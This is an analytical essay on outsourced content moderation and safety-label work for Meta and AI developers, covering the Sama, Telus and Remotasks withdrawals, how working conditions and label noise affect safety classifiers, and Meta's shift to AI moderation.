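Sama lost more work in 2026. In late February, two Swedish newspapers reported that Sama workers in Nairobi had reviewed intimate videos from Meta's smart glasses. Meta paused the work in March and then ended the contract, telling the BBC that Sama did not "meet our standards". Sama said Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement thinks Meta meant "standards of secrecy", according to the BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline. Meta did not address his allegation.

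The timing strongly suggests that the glasses story played some part, since Meta has said it paused the contract to look into the workers' claims. But the timing does not show what Meta objected to. A client could reasonably worry that a contractor's staff were discussing its users' private footage, or it could resent the embarrassment. Meta could make its explanation more convincing by naming the standard that Sama failed to meet.

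Sama issued its redundancy notice to 1,108 people on 16 April. According to HapaKenya (2026), the Oversight Lab said they reportedly had to leave the premises by 22 April and called this unlawful. Leaving a building does not necessarily end a job, because an employer can pay people to stay at home until their notice expires. But the contract with Meta was due to end that month, according to Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026). MAE, one of the workers now suing over the smart-glasses footage, says he lost his job on 30 April, only two weeks after the notice. An extra month's pay would not necessarily make up for the short notice, because the employer must separately give the labour office a month's warning.

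Capital FM also reports that most of the 1,108 workers were on the programme that Meta ended. Sama would need another reason to dismiss the rest, such as evidence that their jobs depended on Meta's money in some other way.

Telus had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona since 2018. In 2025 it agreed with the main unions on a redundancy package for 2,062 workers, but a smaller union, FIST, wants a court to cancel the dismissals and make Telus rehire everyone. FIST says the companies retaliated against workers who had sued over pay or psychological harm. It also rejects the economic reasons given for the dismissals, because Telus still offers services elsewhere in Europe. At a hearing on 15 September 2026, lawyers for Meta and Telus said the cuts were caused by Meta ending the contract, The Straits Times reports.

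Telus has a good defence if the court looks only at Telus, since a company that has lost a site's only client needs fewer workers. FIST's case therefore depends on why Meta left. FIST argues that the companies formed a single "corporate network", which could make them jointly responsible. Meta's lawyer called the relationship "purely commercial". More than half of the dismissed workers had begun legal action over pay. The others lost their jobs too, which fits an ordinary business closure, although a company could also close a whole site to get rid of the people suing it. The court set no date for its decision.

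Remotasks, which Scale AI owns, treated its workers in Kenya as freelancers, so it had no employees to make redundant when it withdrew from the country in March 2024. The Oversight Lab says Remotasks disabled their accounts without notice and did not pay many of them wages they had earned. A freelancer who could not prove employee status would have no claim to redundancy pay, but the platform would still owe money for work it had accepted. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, more than a year after the withdrawal, so the deal cannot explain why Remotasks left. HapaKenya also reports the Lab's statement that Meta acquired Scale AI that year, which overstates the purchase.

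| Withdrawal | Workers affected | Stated reason | Alleged reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, Nairobi, 2023 | 260 | Sama wanted to concentrate on labelling for computer vision | Reprisal for Motaung's lawsuit |
| Remotasks, Kenya, 2024 | Unknown for Kenya | The platform was ending operations in the workers' location | The Oversight Lab complains about the lack of notice and unpaid wages, not about a hidden motive |
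| Telus, Barcelona, 2025 | 2,062 | Meta ended the contract | Retaliation for claims over pay and mental health |
| Sama, Nairobi, 2026 | 1,108 | Meta says Sama did not meet its standards | Workers spoke about the smart-glasses footage |

### What a trained team takes with it

When a trained team leaves, the client keeps its rulebook and its software, which can include a record of each decision. That record may not include a moderator's reasons for removing one insult and leaving up a similar one. One moderator said in a sworn statement that Sama's trainees could not take notes. If so, much of what they learned about difficult cases may have been kept only in memory.

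Moderators' language skills are harder to replace than their knowledge of the rules. A moderator working on posts about the Tigray war had to know Tigrinya or Amharic, as well as the nicknames and slurs each side used. Many of Sama's moderators were foreigners who could stay in Kenya only while they had a job there. After Sama dismissed them, a new vendor had a short time to hire them before they left the country, and a blacklist would have kept it from doing so. In Barcelona, the team that Telus dismissed covered Catalan and Hebrew as well as Spanish, French, Dutch and Portuguese.

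Sama's recruits spent three weeks on Facebook's policies, took tests in the fourth week and usually started on live posts a week later. Some also practised on real material before their accuracy scores counted. Finding people, moving them to Nairobi and fitting out an office took longer than training them. According to the moderators, Meta and Sama were discussing the "ramp of the new vendors" by 13 January 2023, eleven weeks before the planned handover. On 27 March Majorel said it had begun training its recruits, so some of them might have been judging live posts within days of finishing their course.

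Suppose 260 new moderators replace an existing team and each judge 500 posts a day. Their error rate starts five percentage points above the old team's, and the gap closes steadily over 40 working days. In that time, they would make about 130,000 more wrong decisions than the old team would have. Some of these errors would leave violent posts up, and others would remove legitimate posts, such as evidence of a war crime. If the decisions were later used as training data, the errors could also affect the next classifier.

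There seems to be no public measurement of how well posts from eastern and southern Africa were moderated in 2023, while Sama's moderators were on leave and Majorel's were idle. Other people or software must have reviewed those posts, if they were reviewed at all. Meta's public enforcement reports give worldwide figures for each type of content but no error rates by vendor or for Amharic, so a sharp decline in moderation quality in one region could go unnoticed.

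Barcelona might be easier to study. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report indicators of accuracy and the number of human moderators they have for each official EU language. Researchers could compare Meta's figures for Dutch or Portuguese before and after the closure, although other changes to its policies and software in 2025 would complicate the comparison. The reports don't have to cover Catalan or Hebrew, which are not official EU languages.

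A client that buys labelled data can measure how much consistency it loses when it changes teams. It can give the same 500 passages to the departing team and the new one, then compare how often the two teams disagree with how often two members of the old team do. If the teams disagree much more often, the new team is probably applying the definitions differently, even though the written instructions have not changed. This is possible only if the client plans the handover before the old team leaves, which Sama's early withdrawal from its OpenAI contracts in 2022 would have made difficult.

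### Whether liability drives clients away

A client facing lawsuits can make the work safer or move it. Moving is worthwhile financially if

*T* × (*L*₁ − *L*₂) > *C*

where *T* is the number of years the client expects to use the new site, *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the yearly costs of liability per worker at the old and new sites, and *C* is the cost of replacing one worker. Majorel's claimed spending comes to about 870,000 shillings for each of its 230 recruits. If moving saved 300,000 shillings a year in expected liability, the client would recover that cost in about three years.

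The calculation leaves out claims that already exist. Meta cannot escape the Nairobi moderators' petitions by moving its moderation to Accra. The move can only reduce its liability for future claims, and only if Ghana's courts are less demanding than Kenya's. If a law made the client equally liable wherever the work took place, *L*₁ and *L*₂ would be the same and leaving would save it nothing. The EU's due diligence directive partly works this way, because a company's duties apply whichever country its supplier is in.

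Workers who challenged Kenya's outsourcing bill say a senior politician confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw investment unless it passed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Companies have an interest in making such threats, so their actions are better evidence of whether they would leave. Meta was still buying AI training work from Sama in Nairobi in early 2026, almost four years after Motaung sued it, but stopped within weeks of a story about its customers' privacy. In the United States, Facebook agreed to change its tools and kept using vendors, perhaps because the settlement's terms applied to moderation nationwide, so moving from Arizona to Texas would not have avoided them.

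Redundancy law gives a client even less reason to stay, because the vendor pays severance and the amounts are small. Workers on Meta's AI projects reportedly earned 21,000 shillings a month. If all 1,108 workers at Sama earned that wage and had completed three years, their minimum severance would total about 35 million shillings, or $270,000. Even if Kenya made Meta pay all of it in advance, the amount would be too small to affect where Meta trains its AI.

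## How working conditions affect the quality of safety labels

Redundancy law gives a client little reason to look after a vendor's team, but the need for accurate labels might. If tired, hurried or frightened workers make more mistakes, poor conditions also lead to a worse safety filter. The strength of this incentive depends on what kind of mistakes poor conditions cause, and on whether correcting them afterwards would cost the client less than improving conditions.

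### What wrong labels do to a filter

Researchers call errors in training labels label noise. In a hypothetical example, a client sends a vendor 10,000 passages, of which 500 are harmful. The labellers miss 10% of the harmful passages and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. They find 450 harmful passages, miss 50 and flag 190 harmless ones. Of the 640 passages they flag, 450 (70%) are harmful. The table shows what happens if either kind of error doubles.

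| | Original team | Misses double to 20% | False flags double to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages missed | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 190 | 190 | 380 |
| Passages marked harmful | 640 | 590 | 830 |
| Share of these that truly are harmful | 70% | 68% | 54% |
| Share of all 10,000 labels that are right | 97.6% | 97.1% | 95.7% |

Doubling the misses leaves twice as much harmful material among the passages marked safe but barely changes overall accuracy. All three teams meet a 95% accuracy target, which is common in moderation, so that target would not reveal the problem. A worker who marked every passage harmless without reading any would also meet it, because 95% of the passages are harmless. That worker would fall short of the target on a live queue with a higher share of harmful posts, but a client that cares about misses still has to measure them separately.

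### Random and systematic errors

It also matters which passages the labellers get wrong. Suppose that their errors are random, so that they are equally likely to miss any harmful passage. Let *q* be the true probability that a passage of a certain kind is harmful. With enough labels, a classifier trained to reduce the usual loss will give such a passage a score of about

*p* = 0.9*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*) = 0.02 + 0.88*q*

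A plainly harmful passage scores 0.90 instead of 1, and a plainly harmless one scores 0.02 instead of 0. The order of the scores stays the same, so the client can compensate by lowering the filter's blocking threshold. If misses double, the highest score falls to 0.80. A filter that blocks anything above 0.85 would then block nothing, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would still block plainly harmful passages. Random errors do more damage when there are few labels, and a large model can memorise individual mistakes.

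Now suppose the labellers catch everything except 50 threats in a slang none of them knows. They still miss 10% of the harmful passages, but the classifier learns that threats in this slang are harmless. A lower threshold won't help, because these threats score no higher than ordinary conversation. More labels from the same team would only reinforce the error.

Testing may not reveal this kind of error either, because if the same team labels the test passages, a classifier that lets every slang threat through can get a perfect score. Random errors, by contrast, make a good classifier look worse than it is. Tested against the original team's labels, a perfect classifier would flag only 450 of the 640 passages marked harmful, so it would seem to miss about 30% of them.

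### Speed targets

Hurried work can produce systematic errors. If moderators in Nairobi watched only the first and last 15 seconds of a video, as Mahlet Yilma Lemma swore they did, they would miss any violence that appeared only in the middle.

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in India and concluded that demands for efficiency help shape their decisions. Chatterjee told the University of Queensland (2025) that these moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. That allows about 19 seconds per item, or 17 with an hour of breaks. The posts came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, so moderators often had to judge posts from unfamiliar contexts in that time. The interviews are good evidence of the pace, but they do not measure how many decisions were wrong.

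Pay adds to the pressure. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that performance bonuses can make up a quarter of a moderator's pay. The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. Some of them lost money when they missed their targets, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*. If marking a post safe takes one click and removing it requires choosing among several policies, a worker who is behind on targets has a reason to mark doubtful posts safe.

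The best measurements of labelling speed come from an easier task than safety labelling. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, asked three undergraduates to label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three speak natively. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to categorise. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds. But they spent almost exactly as long on tweets they all agreed on as on the others.

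Working fast may do little harm to label quality when the items are short and people set their own pace. But a quota can prevent a worker from slowing down for a difficult item. To measure the effect of quotas, a vendor would have to assign them at random and have experts check the workers' decisions.

### Fatigue and desensitisation

The Setswana students did become less consistent over time. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of a statistic called kappa:

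κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

*P* is the share of paired labels that match, and *k* is the number of possible labels, here five. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and about 0 if everyone guesses at random. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Two of the students also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, a possible sign that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

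Fatigue is only one explanation for the decline in agreement. The later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students labelled them further apart in time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students labelled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they were probably working side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still talk. If they discussed the tweets, their early agreement was artificially high, and part of the later decline does not reflect worse labelling.

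Even if agreement really fell, that would not show how many labels were wrong, and labelling the mood of a tweet is far less upsetting than watching a video of a killing. The study is still a warning to any client that relies on a small team for months.

Workers' own reports suggest that label quality can decline within a single session. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five people who searched political tweets for arguments with unstated premises consistently reported that their work became significantly worse after two hours. The industry guide that Selena Scola cited against Facebook sets a four-hour limit on viewing disturbing material to protect workers' health. A limit meant to protect accuracy might need to be stricter.

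If workers desensitised to violence began to grade it as milder, their labels would be systematically wrong. The evidence for this is mostly testimony. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography in Kenya for eight hours a day, said he no longer felt anything when he saw someone naked. His account concerns his health rather than the accuracy of his labels, and a person who feels nothing can still recognise nudity. Desensitisation is more likely to distort severity ratings than yes-or-no labels.

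Labellers might also come to share the views they read. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, interviewed people who had just moderated hateful comments in an experiment. One had seen comments attacking baseball players and began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong. A labeller persuaded in this way could start marking such attacks as fair criticism. The experiment lasted less than an hour for each person, so it can't show whether this happens over months of work.

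### Unclear rules and unanswered questions

Unclear rules are perhaps the most likely source of systematic error, because workers who misread a rule the same way make the same mistake. If OpenAI never answered the Sama worker's question about ambiguous consent, the team would have had to guess whenever a similar story came up.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) compares two people who labelled toxic language without detailed criteria with two who received criteria and five hours of training. The untrained pair rated their confidence in their labels at 2 and 3 out of 5, and the trained pair at 4.5 and 4. But the trained pair spent 7 and 8 hours on the labelling itself, compared with 4 and 4.5 hours for the untrained pair. A vendor whose price assumes the faster pace loses money by training people to apply the rules carefully.

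Four people's confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, and one answer points to a likely systematic error. An annotator who worked without criteria found much of the African American English in the data hard to understand. If such a worker marked unfamiliar expressions as toxic, a classifier trained on those labels could learn to penalise the dialect.

Fear can keep workers from reporting a bad rule. GIZ describes a "low tolerance for workers' mistakes" in moderation, alongside targets for volume and accuracy. A moderator who might lose her job over a few errors has good reason not to mention that she may have misapplied a rule for weeks. Joshua Sklar, the former Accenture moderator, said that people who took problems straight to Facebook risked a reprimand. Neither GIZ nor Sklar gives a count of the wrong decisions that resulted.

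Audits can make the problem worse. A moderator's accuracy score normally measures agreement with an auditor. If the auditor misunderstands a rule, a moderator who understands it has to choose between the right answer and a good score. Once the whole team has learned to copy the auditor, its accuracy scores are high even though it is applying the rule incorrectly.

Confidentiality affects label quality less directly. An agreement not to discuss the work with outsiders normally still allows a labeller to ask a supervisor for help, but it can stop them from asking a friend what a regional insult means or comparing interpretations with people at another vendor who apply the same rules. The University of Queensland notes that platforms often treat the rules as trade secrets. Workers who contributed to the Data Workers' Inquiry describe inadequate training in Syria and opaque rules in Brazil. This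 is all testimony about working conditions and does not measure how secrecy affects labels.

Regular contact with the people who commission the work may make labels more consistent. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), researchers met regularly with the people who rated online comments for qualities such as reasoning and compassion. These raters agreed with each other more than workers in a traditional labelling job did, and one called the meetings "extremely helpful". The two projects may have differed in other ways, and meetings can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer. But if five labellers ask a client's engineer the same question, the engineer learns that a definition is faulty, which is hard to discover from a finished batch. The raters also said that toxic comments distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work.

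### Blurring, greyscale and exposure limits

A client can also change what workers see, but a tool that hides disturbing details may hide the evidence a moderator needs.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested how blurring images affects the people who label them. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each sorted nine images into categories such as sexual, graphic and safe, using one of six designs. A medium blur that workers could not remove reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by about 27. Another group saw a strong blur but could clear a small area by moving the mouse over it. These workers were as fast and accurate as those who saw the original images, and only 18% of them said that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals.

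The effect of blurring depended on its design. When workers had to click to clear each blurred area, 51% expected the work to drain them, a larger share than with no blur. All these figures come from one short task with fairly obvious images, so they may not apply to a moderator who spends a whole shift on borderline cases.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied moderators doing live review work at Google. The moderators worked normally for two weeks, then spent two weeks with images in greyscale (76 people) or blurred (37 people). Greyscale improved the mood of those who used it, and they still flagged the most violent images effectively. The blur irritated the other group, even though they could hover over an image to see the original. Because everyone used the normal images first, some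 may have felt better with greyscale because they expected to.

Text is harder to soften because its meaning causes the harm. Park and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups, each of which moderated 100 comments on a fictional news site. The first group saw the comments unchanged. The second saw them after software had hidden the target of each insult. The third saw them with the targets hidden and offensive wording replaced by milder paraphrases. The fourth saw the same version as the third but could reveal the original words.

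All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, with no significant difference between them. Yet 75% of the people asked about the paraphrases thought they gave emotional protection. A company that only asked its moderators for their opinion of the tool would have called it a success. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group. Recall, the share of hateful comments that people removed, was 71% in the fourth group and 62% among those who saw the originals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

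People shown the paraphrases took about 26 minutes to finish the task instead of 18, so a moderator with a fixed quota might have to turn the tool off. Those people also rated the comments as less hateful. This may not matter to a client that only wants to know whether to remove a comment, but if a client trains a model on severity ratings, the lower ratings would introduce a systematic error into its data.

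Together, the experiments support tools that let workers choose what to reveal over a permanent blur, provided that the contract allows for slower work. In *The People Behind the Screens*, UNI Global Union calls for blurring and greyscale. It also calls for an end to productivity targets on the worst material, which would make those tools more useful by allowing workers to slow down.

There is less evidence on exposure limits, another of the union's demands. Park and colleagues summarise two experiments on breaks. In one, people who annotated videos of car accidents felt fewer negative emotions if they watched pleasant videos between sessions. In the other, relaxing images did not help people who moderated abusive text. Neither experiment tested how many hours people could safely work. Vendors could begin to study this by using their existing records to compare error rates in each hour of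 a shift.

### Correcting labels afterwards

A client can also pay for checks that catch mistakes after workers have made them. The commonest is to have several people label the same passage and take the majority answer. If three people from the original team label every passage and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority misses a harmful one is

3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 0.028

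The three would miss 14 of the 500 harmful passages instead of 50, and wrongly flag about 11 harmless ones instead of 190.

If exhausting shifts doubled each worker's misses to 20%, the majority would miss 10.4%, or 52 passages, almost the same as one labeller from the original team. The client would be using three workers to offset the effect of fatigue on misses, which would also triple workers' total exposure to harmful passages. This may still be the less expensive choice for the client if labour is cheap and the vendor bears the cost of illness.

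Taking a vote among annotators does not help when they all make the same mistake. Three annotators who don't know a slang term will all miss a threat that uses it. Voting can also make a disputed question look settled. Park and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Gordon and colleagues of a popular test for detecting toxic comments. After the reanalysis adjusted for how consistent the annotators were, one model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

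Expert review can correct shared mistakes, but only in the passages the experts see. If they check the 640 passages marked harmful, they can remove all 190 false flags but will find none of the 50 harmful passages marked safe. If they also check a random 500 of the passages marked safe, they can expect to find about three of these misses. If the team had missed twice as many, they could expect to find about five. The difference is too small to show reliably that the team's work has deteriorated.

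Such checks can hide poor conditions from anyone who sees only the finished dataset. A vendor can discard a tired worker's labels, replace the worker and deliver a clean batch. Averages can hide poor conditions too. The Setswana dataset had an overall kappa of 0.76, "excellent" on the usual scale, although agreement had fallen to 0.60 by the last batch. Abdulmumin and colleagues published the time of every label, so others can see the decline. A client that asked vendors for the original labels, with times and later corrections, could look for the same pattern. It might also learn things about the workplace that a court would later hold against it.

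### Replacing reviewers with AI

Automation could remove the problem by replacing the workers. Meta has publicly gone furthest. It expects to save billions of dollars a year by having language models review posts and advertisements, 凤凰网科技 reports. According to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), Meta aims to cut human review of some formats by more than 90% by the end of 2026. This does not mean that it will dismiss nine in ten reviewers. Other platforms are also moving toward automation. In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk while investing more in AI.

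Meta reports that in early tests its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company gave more modest averages in November 2026, with the systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finding 10% more violations. If reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases, 13% fewer mistakes means 435 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 500.

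Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They said the systems handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. Meta could help settle this by publishing error rates for each language. The comparison with humans also depends on which humans Meta tested, since AI that outperforms people who have 17 seconds for each post may not outperform rested people with time to think.

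RedUSERS reports that Meta used Google's Gemini before switching to its own model trained on moderators' decisions. Training on millions of decisions averages out many random errors, so such a model can make fewer mistakes than the moderators, but it doesn't remove the mistakes they shared. If moderators in Nairobi consistently misread a rule or skipped the middle of videos, the model may repeat the resulting errors long after they have left, when fewer people remain to notice them.

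AI developers increasingly use models to make training labels. In 2025 Anthropic described safety classifiers trained on examples that language models had generated from the company's written rules about permitted and forbidden content. This spares workers from reading thousands of real passages, but an error in the rules can spread through the whole dataset. People also spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat an early version of the classifiers, which required them to think up harmful requests.

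Abdulmumin and colleagues tested models on the Setswana task, and GPT-5 did best, scoring 62.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Later models probably do better. The test treated the students' majority labels as correct, so some of GPT-5's apparent errors may have been the students' mistakes. A developer who wants to replace human labels with a model's in a language like Setswana still needs careful human labels to test the model.

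### Which cases still reach people

Moderation has shifted quickly from people to automation. In 2024 X reported that people had handled all but 0.25% of the more than two million posts it removed for hate speech, according to Park and colleagues. Meta now plans to leave risky decisions to people, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

The cases that Meta still leaves to human reviewers are not necessarily the most disturbing. Many appeals come from people whose accounts the software disabled by mistake, and reviewing them may be more tedious than traumatic. Reports to the police are more likely to involve child abuse or death threats. Automating repetitive reviews of graphic material should reduce the total amount that people see, but Meta has not published how much each remaining reviewer sees.

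Automation can reduce the total number of graphic posts that people review while increasing the number each moderator sees. Suppose a moderator reviews 500 posts a day, of which 50 are graphic. AI then takes over 90% of the ordinary posts but only half of the graphic ones, leaving 45 ordinary and 25 graphic posts for every 500 that people used to review. The company cuts staff to match, so each remaining moderator still reviews 500 posts a day. About 179 of these are now graphic, more than three times as many as before. The company could truthfully say that it had halved total human exposure, but to protect the remaining moderators it would also have to lower their daily quota.

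Some Meta teams have lost "half or two-thirds of their staff," according to the Guardian report quoted in Heer (2026), *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. Harrison Dupré says the same teams have half or two-thirds of their staff left, but the direct quotation is more reliable. If staff numbers fall faster than the number of hard cases, reviewers will have less time for each hard case. Errors in these decisions matter more than before, because Meta could use the decisions to evaluate and retrain the AI.

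### Whether liability improves labels

It is uncertain how much working conditions affect moderators' decisions. In an article about their interviews in India, Chatterjee and her colleagues write that "we don't have much data on this" (quoted in Glasswings' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, 2025). Any effect of liability is even less certain. The experiments and comparisons above concern pace, rules, contact with researchers and viewing tools. None compares label quality under different liability rules, so they cannot show that making clients liable would improve the clients' filters.

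The law could also make labels worse. Labels may improve when a client's engineers answer workers' questions directly, but a client that fears being treated as the workers' employer might tell its engineers to deal only with the vendor's managers. The client would have less reason to do this if the rules made it responsible for the workers' safety whether or not it counted as their employer.

Facebook promised new viewing tools in its 2020 settlement with injured moderators, and it could have measured the effect of this liability-driven change. If it introduced the tools gradually, it could have had experts recheck a sample of decisions from moderators who already had them and from others who were still waiting. Counting misses and false flags separately, and surveying both groups about their health, would have shown whether the tools made moderation more accurate as well as improving moderators'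 health.
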